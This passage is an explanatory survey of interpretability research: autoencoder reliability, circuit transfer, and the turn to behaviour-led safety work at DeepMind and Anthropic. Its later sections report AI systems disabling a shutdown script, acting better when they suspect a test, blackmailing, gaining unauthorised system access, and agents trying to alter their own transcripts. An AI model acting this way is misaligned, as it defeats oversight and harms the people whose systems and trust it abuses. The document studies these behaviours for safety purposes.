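The training text mattered more than the version of the model. An autoencoder trained on chat text and the base model's activations recovered the refusal direction better than one trained on web text and the chat model's activations. These results come from one small model and one autoencoder per combination. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained with different random seeds differ considerably, so the choice of seed may account for part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

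*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an autoencoder can score well on reconstruction and similar measures without a very large amount of text, but that training on more text of the same kind makes its features more reproducible. A researcher who stops training when the scores level off may therefore have a list of features that another run wouldn't reproduce.

*FaithfulSAE* (2025) attributes some of this unreliability to training sparse autoencoders on text unlike the model's own training data, and proposes training them on text the model generates itself. This could keep the autoencoders from learning features that reflect quirks of outside text. But the generated text could also leave out whatever the model seldom writes unprompted, such as its response to an unusual attack.

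A feature that works on one subject may not work on another. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features in Gemma 2 models that indicate whether a question is answerable. The features transferred inconsistently to new kinds of question. Within a single kind of question, simple classifiers trained on the residual stream did better than the features.

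### Circuits on changed prompts

The indirect-object circuit is a good test of transfer because its algorithm, which discards any repeated name, should fail if both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues had tried such prompts on GPT-2 Small, but not on the circuit alone. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested both the model and the circuit on them in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They added one or two short sentences, such as "Mary was happy", to the usual prompts, in which John gives something to Mary. They measured how strongly the model and the circuit each favoured the right name on 200 prompts of each type.

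| Mentions of the right name | Model's gap | Circuit's gap | Circuit's gap as a share of the model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The circuit performed better than the model it was supposed to explain, and Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test circuits.

1. In the full model, the heads that detect repeated names respond to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". Later heads then turn some attention away from both names.
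2. To test the circuit, researchers replace everything that passes along connections outside it with averages. The original prompts had only one "Mary", so the circuit has no connection that carries a second one to those heads.
3. The heads therefore receive only "John" as a repeated name, and the circuit suppresses "John" every time.

When the team searched for circuits again using the new prompts, they found the same 26 heads, with 10 more connections for each extra "Mary". These circuits recovered a little under 80% of the model's gap. The heads carried over to the new prompts but the algorithm didn't, since discarding every repeated name would leave no name to output. The model does better when the right name comes first, and one early head attends mostly to whichever name came first, which may be part of how the model chooses between repeated names.

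These prompts are all similar to one another. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made larger changes to the grammar, complexity or subject matter of four standard tasks, and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, the circuit found on each variant also worked on the other. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did.

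One task lists which object is in which box and asks what a particular box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, where 1 matches the full model. It scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

A researcher who mixed the variants in one dataset might miss such differences. Rai and colleagues showed this by mixing addition problems with box problems and searching for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B.

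| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit probably combines two mechanisms, although it looks like one good explanation of both tasks. Almost all of its connections (98%) also appear in at least one of the separate circuits. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by which connections matter on each one, then searching for a circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses about the mechanisms.

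Circuits can also look different when the mechanism is the same. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a model sees "A B C D", then later "A B C", and should continue with "D". They varied only how common the tokens were and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. Circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. But the connections specific to one group of tokens also helped with the others. A core shared by most groups gave at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest.

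Repeated searches on the same group of tokens also produced different circuits, so much of the variation came from the search. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked whether their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The tests distinguished the two rules.

The two studies agree where they overlap. Rai and colleagues also tested models on continuing repeated sequences, and the circuits for this task transferred in both directions in all nine pairs. Copying may be a more uniform behaviour than looking up the contents of a box. But failure to transfer doesn't prove that there is a second mechanism, because Rai and colleagues limited each circuit to 5% of the model's connections, and a circuit that small could omit a connection that matters little on one variant and a lot on another.

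Similarly, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that different kinds of refusal give different directions, but adding any of them makes a model refuse more requests, including harmless ones. A label based on the prompts that produced one of these directions would therefore describe its effect too narrowly.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Many interpretability methods replace part of a network with something simpler that people can study. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested whether such replacements still match the original on new kinds of input in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023). They trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets of 20 types. To choose the right closing bracket, the second attention layer has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. It compares a vector for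 the current token with a vector for each earlier one to find it.

The team compressed these vectors to as few as four numbers, keeping the directions along which they varied most in 1,000 training sequences. On familiar arrangements of brackets, the compressed model made nearly all the same predictions as the original. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the compressed model often disagreed with it. The compression seems to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, and lost finer detail. Knowing only whether a depth is odd or even is enough to distinguish depth 3 from depth 4, but not from depth 5.

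Another simplification led to the opposite error. When Friedman and colleagues forced the layer to attend only to its highest-scoring token, the simplified model matched the original on every test except brackets nested more deeply than in training. On those it was slightly more accurate, so someone who relied on it would have overestimated how well the original handles them.

The same study found a similar gap in four-layer models trained on Java code. Compressed attention heads agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, although deeper nesting within Java made no clear difference. The gap was larger when the model had to close a bracket or repeat an earlier name. Compressing one head, apparently an induction head, reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in another language.

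These models were small, and the team simplified only one component at a time. Simplifying a whole circuit might produce larger errors, but fewer inputs might be unfamiliar to a large model trained on varied text. Friedman and colleagues compare the problem to early research on the retina, which used simple bars and grids. Later experiments with more natural images found cells that respond only when an object moves differently from its background, which the simple patterns could not have revealed.

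### Ordinary text and unexpected behaviour

In a November 2026 post, testingthewaters applies this concern to the claim that most neurons are already legible. testingthewaters cites one reason Elhage and colleagues gave in 2021 for looking inside language models, which is that people keep discovering new and sometimes harmful behaviours long after training. If the purpose is to explain and anticipate such surprises, an account of a model's neurons has to work in unfamiliar situations, and success on ordinary text doesn't establish that it will. As a simple test, testingthewaters suggests asking whether we learn more about the model's behaviour from an explanation than from the prompt itself.

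It proposes five kinds of text for testing explanations:

- new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, such as observations from a randomly generated process
- gibberish
- strings known to make models behave strangely
- text that developers emphasised late in training, such as system prompts and statements of how the model should behave
- jailbreaks and other malicious prompts.

The post raises the question of which texts the neuron studies used, but doesn't show that they were all ordinary. Tigges and colleagues ran one test on new passages that a model wrote from the neuron descriptions. Its success is good evidence that the descriptions apply to new examples of what they describe. The test can't reveal that a neuron also responds to something its description leaves out, because passages written from the description wouldn't be designed to include it.

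Shone and Dunlap come closer to an answer by using neurons to detect harmful text and to find hidden behaviours in models. But researchers had deliberately trained those behaviours into the models, and unintended behaviours may be harder to find.

A more direct answer would start with descriptions based on ordinary text and leave them unchanged. Researchers could then run the model on all five kinds of text and measure three things:

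1. How well do the descriptions predict the neurons' activations, compared with ordinary text and with descriptions of random directions?
2. Do the strongest activations still account for most of the model's predictions?
3. Can people who see the prompt and the descriptions of the active neurons predict the model's response better than people who see only the prompt?

The third measurement is closest to the original purpose. Descriptions could predict activations accurately and still add nothing, for example if a reader learned from them only that a chemistry prompt had activated chemistry neurons. Results might also differ between the five kinds of text. Poor predictions on gibberish would matter much less than poor predictions on jailbreaks, where the model might do something harmful.

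### Claims with a stated range

An explanation can be useful without being general. A circuit-tracing graph explains one token on one prompt, and researchers present it that way. The autoencoder trained on chat text is the better tool for studying refusal, even if it would be a poor one for studying web pages. A company whose model reads only insurance forms may only need an explanation that holds for those forms.

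Researchers can mislead readers by wording a finding more broadly than their test supports. "Neuron 221 detects questions about songs" is false, whereas the accurate version, "Among these Quora questions, those about songs activate neuron 221 most strongly", also lets the next researcher see what to check. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* notes that understanding even one traced circuit can take hours. Nobody could therefore produce a separate explanation for every situation a model will encounter.

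People may send a deployed model prompts very different from those researchers used to test an explanation. A classifier like the one that told BERT's four data sources apart could flag prompts whose activations look unfamiliar. Attackers have fooled activation-based monitors, so this method would probably catch accidental mismatches better than deliberate attacks.

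## What changes when research starts from the behaviour?

Most circuit studies began with a method and looked for a behaviour that suited it. In 2025 and 2026, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic largely reversed this order. They now tend to start with something worrying that a current model does, and try any method that might explain or change it. The behaviour no longer needs to follow a textbook algorithm or produce a one-word answer, but someone usually has to notice it before it gets studied.

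### Why DeepMind changed direction

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the DeepMind team announced that it had given up complete reverse engineering as its goal. It now looks for problems that could affect whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, turns out well, and picks the ones that suit its researchers' skills.

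The team was disappointed by its own and others' progress. Some of the obstacles it lists are familiar: features overlap in superposition, models compensate for ablations, and dictionaries leave reconstruction errors that show no sign of going away. Nor is there any sign that networks designed to be interpretable will become efficient enough for the largest models.

Other obstacles come from how people now use models. A circuit study typically explains one next token. An agent may write thousands of tokens, call tools and read the results, and everything it writes affects what it does later. The agent also picks tokens partly at random, and researchers can't trace small changes backwards through a random choice. When circuit tracing worked, researchers needed an hour or two to get the overall picture for one token. At that rate, one person would need 10 to 20 working years to study a 20,000-token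 session. Most of those tokens don't matter, but nobody has a reliable way to tell in advance which ones do.

Models have also become more interesting to study. Some now show signs of deception, exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, or recognising when they are being tested. Researchers can also create "model organisms", which are models trained to have a particular flaw, so that they have a known answer to check their methods against.

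The DeepMind team calls complete reverse engineering one bet among several and argues that an additional researcher would probably do more good elsewhere. It doesn't say that this is impossible or that everyone should stop working on it. The argument depends partly on timing, because the team wants its work to be useful within about ten years.

The team measures progress with proxy tasks. A researcher picks a distant goal, such as detecting deception in future models, and then a task on current models that should track it. Success on a good proxy task would persuade the researcher that the distant goal was closer. Lower reconstruction error is a poor proxy because nobody knows how low it has to be before an autoencoder becomes useful for a given purpose.

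Explaining a behaviour may not require interpretability tools. In one of the team's cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and was warned that it would be shut down if it asked for the next problem. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, and concluded that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied.

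This is good evidence against a strong drive to survive, at least in that setting. It is weaker evidence against a mild preference for carrying on, because a firm instruction might override that too. The method also depends on the model writing down the reasoning that matters.

### Putting sparse autoencoders to work

The team's views on proxy tasks came largely from its experience with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few dictionary entries. The team worked on them for much of 2024 and spent the first half of that year trying to improve their reconstruction and sparsity scores. Nanda says in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that he didn't learn much from this. The team learned more once it asked what the autoencoders could do.

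| Task | Did researchers know what to look for? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Classify unfamiliar kinds of data | Yes | Generally no more robust than ordinary classifiers |
| Make a model forget something | Yes | Poor |
| Stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising tests | Yes | No better than a simple steering direction |
| Find a goal that others had trained into a model | No | Useful |
| Find out what happens inside models when they invent facts or write ahead | No | Revealed signals for familiar names and for planned words |

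Classifiers built from a few interpretable entries mostly didn't cope better with new kinds of data. The team had expected them to, because they would rely on meaningful properties instead of accidents of the training set.

The work on familiar names shows that autoencoders are useful for finding signals nobody was looking for. Researchers supervised by the team were studying invented answers when they came across autoencoder entries that seemed to track whether the model knew facts about a person or thing. Steering with these entries could make the model invent facts about a name it didn't know, or say it knew nothing about one it did.

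This pattern probably arises because a classifier with labelled examples can use any direction that separates them, while a dictionary has to divide its limited entries among everything in its training text. The dictionary's wider coverage helps little when a researcher already has labels, but without them it provides candidates that the researcher might never have considered.

These results tell us about how useful autoencoders are, but much less about whether features are the network's real units, since a dictionary of real features could still do worse than a classifier trained for one task. The DeepMind team cut back its work on autoencoders because the benefits didn't seem to justify the effort, but it didn't call them useless. Others have kept developing them. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026, Der, Kamath and Thompson describe a version that averages over whole turns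 of a conversation.

### A model that recognised its tests

The DeepMind team's main example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic put it in scenarios designed to tempt it into misaligned actions, meaning actions that go against its developers' intentions. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports the results from the model's system card, a document on its capabilities and safety. Sonnet 4.5 took the misaligned action in none of 100 scenarios, but it said it suspected a test in more than 80% of them. The perfect score might therefore be better evidence of how the model behaves in tests than of how it behaves elsewhere.

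Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic tried to remove the suspicion. The procedure is simple:

1. Run the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", and record an activation, h, from each.
2. Subtract one from the other to get a direction, v = h(fictional) − h(real).
3. Run the test scenarios again, replacing each activation h at the chosen place with h − cv, where c sets the strength of the change.
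4. Count how often the model mentions a test and how often it takes the misaligned action.

The model mentioned tests less often, and with some directions it took the misaligned action in up to 8–9% of cases, though the rate was 0–5% in most settings. Random directions had neither effect, so merely disturbing the model doesn't explain the result.

The usually quoted figure of roughly 8% needs some care because it is close to the highest of several results. As an invented example, suppose the true rate is 4% under every setting, and researchers try ten settings on 100 independent scenarios each. The chance that at least one setting reaches 8% is about 39%. The original zero isn't exact either, because a model that misbehaves 3% of the time would show no misaligned actions in 100 scenarios about 5% of the time. The experiment is convincing evidence that the zero was misleading, but it gives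 a poor estimate of how often the model would misbehave outside a test.

The researchers learned that certain directions affect both what the model says about tests and what it does in them. They didn't learn how the model recognises a test, or how recognising one leads to better behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the model as deliberately choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Henry reports that Anthropic thinks recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Anthropic also notes that even the worst steered result was no worse than the previous model's rate of about 11%.

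On either account, the model may behave worse when it doesn't suspect a test, but the remedies differ. If the model only needed reminding, developers could put a reminder in its instructions. If it was trying to pass, a reminder might only give it another clue that it was being tested. Researchers could subtract the direction, add an explicit reminder, and see whether the misaligned actions disappear. That wouldn't fully settle the question, since a model could also obey the reminder for other reasons.

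Partial understanding was enough to show that the original test was unreliable, which was the practical problem. The DeepMind team reasonably takes this as evidence that useful work doesn't have to wait for a full explanation.

Lindsey's team began with a question rather than a proxy task. They asked what would happen if the model thought it was in ordinary use, and found that it blackmailed people more often. According to the DeepMind team, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research. In this case, a target could have misled the researchers. Several directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without bringing back any blackmail, so a researcher who searched for the direction that produced the most blackmail might have found one that caused it whatever the model believed about being tested.

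### Anthropic's new priorities

A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing what models do at other levels of abstraction.

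Models increasingly reason without writing their reasoning down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepMind's study of shutdown relied on a chain of thought that revealed the model's confusion. If models stop writing their reasoning down, researchers will have to look for such confusion in the activations.

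Real incidents are another reason to start from the behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations, and another in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic blames security failures and two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Lindsey argues that investigating such incidents often depends on finding out what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its context drove the decision.

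Written records can be a poor guide to this. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, outside investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. Henry notes that the agents had looked for ways to alter their own transcripts, and that the investigators found small alterations in roughly 7% of those they evaluated. The investigators couldn't query the main model involved, and their report doesn't mention its activations. Activations would have been a separate source of evidence, although existing tools might not have worked on such long sessions.

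Lindsey's team also wants to understand how training generalises. It says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", changing a model's character only in narrow contexts. But Anthropic found that training on stories about AIs behaving admirably, and on documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow, improved behaviour on tests that looked nothing like them. Training on examples of good behaviour alone was often not enough. A circuit for one prompt can't explain this difference between the two kinds of training.

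### The case for full understanding

Many researchers still want to reverse engineer whole networks. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, part of an online survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work on this full-time. It lists Leo Gao, the lead author of OpenAI's 2025 work on weight-sparse transformers, among them.

That work is one of the better arguments for the ambitious approach, because Gao and colleagues used their understanding of a circuit to predict the model's mistakes on very long lists. Subtracting a direction from Sonnet 4.5 changed its behaviour, but didn't give researchers a comparable way to predict when the method would stop working.

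Ambitious research could also reveal problems that nobody has noticed. testingthewaters recalls that Elhage and colleagues hoped in 2021 that reverse engineering would explain known safety problems, identify new ones, and perhaps anticipate problems in models that didn't exist yet. Research that starts from a known problem is well suited to the first goal. It can contribute to the other two, but mostly by luck or by extending what researchers have learned from current models.

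Some of the obstacles may also be smaller than they seemed in 2025. If Cammarata is right that researchers can skip untangling superposition and have AI agents run experiments on the neurons at scale, one of the DeepMind team's reasons for changing direction is much weaker. The team's other reasons still apply. A clear label for every neuron wouldn't explain a decision that an agent reached over thousands of tokens.

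The DeepMind team would judge ambitious work by its results on practical tasks, like any other work. An ambitious researcher could object that this is unfair to a theory that becomes useful only when it is nearly complete. The team replies that long-term progress usually comes in smaller steps that researchers can test, and that a prediction about a model's behaviour counts as a practical result. Gao and colleagues' prediction about long lists would meet this standard, so ambitious work can satisfy it. The two sides disagree mainly about how long to wait between such results, and whether there will be enough time before much more powerful models arrive.

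Simple methods have so far worked better on known problems in current models. The argument for full understanding is strongest for problems that nobody has identified, though there is also the least evidence that it works on those.

### What problem-led research assumes

A researcher has to know which concept to look for before building a steering direction. This was easy with Sonnet 4.5 because the model kept saying it suspected a test. The researchers would have had much less reason to write the two prompts used to build the direction if the model had recognised tests without saying so.

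Some newer tools don't need a concept in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone:

activation h → description → rebuilt activation ĥ

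Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h. In pre-release checks of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

This relaxes one assumption but relies on another, that words can express what the activation contains. The training also doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code in which a misleading sentence stands for some internal state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their cases with independent methods. AI agents with the tool also did better than agents without it at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, a task with a known answer.

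Even when researchers know which concept they want to study, they still have to isolate it, because two contrasting prompts usually differ in more than one way. Suppose a model tracks how much a situation looks like a test, how much it looks like fiction, and how high the stakes are. Two prompts chosen to differ in how much they look like a test may also differ in the other two respects.

| | Test | Fiction | Stakes |
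|---|---|---|---|
| "Fictional" prompt | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| "Real" prompt | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Direction v (the difference) | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Activation in a safety test | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| The same activation minus v | 0 | −2 | 3 |

Subtracting v removes the impression of a test, as intended. It also makes the situation look less fictional than any ordinary text would, and makes the stakes seem higher. If the model then misbehaves more often, any of the three changes could be responsible. A random direction is a weak control, because in a space with thousands of dimensions it will barely affect any of the three. Better controls would change only how fictional the situation looks, or only how high the stakes seem. Researchers could also average over many pairs of prompts that have little in common except that one prompt in each pair suggests a test.

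Proxy tasks can also diverge from the goals they stand for. The DeepMind team itself warns of this, giving the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write something like "I should lie now".

| Distant goal | Proxy task | How they could come apart |
|---|---|---|
| Future models behave the same in tests as elsewhere | Suppress test recognition in a current model | Future models may recognise tests in a way that one direction doesn't capture |
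| Find hidden goals in powerful models | Find a goal that other researchers trained into a model | Goals that arise by accident may leave different traces |
| Detect deception in future models | Catch current models lying about, say, faked test results | The detector may depend on the model openly planning to lie |

The first two gaps are hard to measure before future models exist. Researchers can get some warning by trying a method on several generations of models without adjusting it. If the method has to change for each generation, there is little reason to expect it to work on the next one.

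Finally, someone has to decide which behaviours are worth worrying about. Deception, blackmail and resistance to shutdown are easy to recognise because people do similar things. A harmful habit with no human equivalent might not get a name, let alone a proxy task. Broad searches for strange behaviour help somewhat, though they still miss behaviour that looks normal. The DeepMind team searched transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's training for anything strange and found signs of frustration and some awareness of being tested.

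For the same reason, a team that checks a model for five known problems and finds none has learned very little about whether the model has a sixth. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Nanda as saying that interpretability could demonstrate misalignment, but that "failure to do so tells us little".

### What gains attention and what loses it

Researchers now focus more on hidden goals, unspoken reasoning, models' ability to recognise tests, the causes of real incidents, and the effects of training on a model's character. Few of these topics would have met the requirements for a circuit study, such as a short output and a known algorithm.

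Researchers who start from the behaviour are likely to study grammar, arithmetic and factual recall less, and to use small models less. The DeepMind team advises against exploring toy models and GPT-2 Small because they differ so much from leading models that a researcher may end up studying their quirks. It applies the same caution to model organisms. It thinks projects on them can still be worthwhile but need a better justification.

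That advice is sensible for a team with a deadline, but following it could mean missing useful findings. Researchers found the backup heads in the indirect-object circuit by studying GPT-2 Small, and the team now cites this kind of compensation as one reason to doubt causal experiments on large models. Researchers working on a proxy task about deception might never have discovered it.

The new priorities also favour researchers inside AI companies. The DeepMind team attributes some of Lindsey's success to early access to new models' internals and to private training data, where there is plenty left to discover. Researchers elsewhere can study open models, but they usually can't examine the model involved in an incident at a company.

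Ordinary competent behaviour may be the easiest to neglect because it raises no alarm, but investigators will still need to know what it looks like inside a model. For example, if they find a signal for "avoiding detection" in an agent that broke into a server, they have to check whether the same signal appears when an agent fixes a routine bug.
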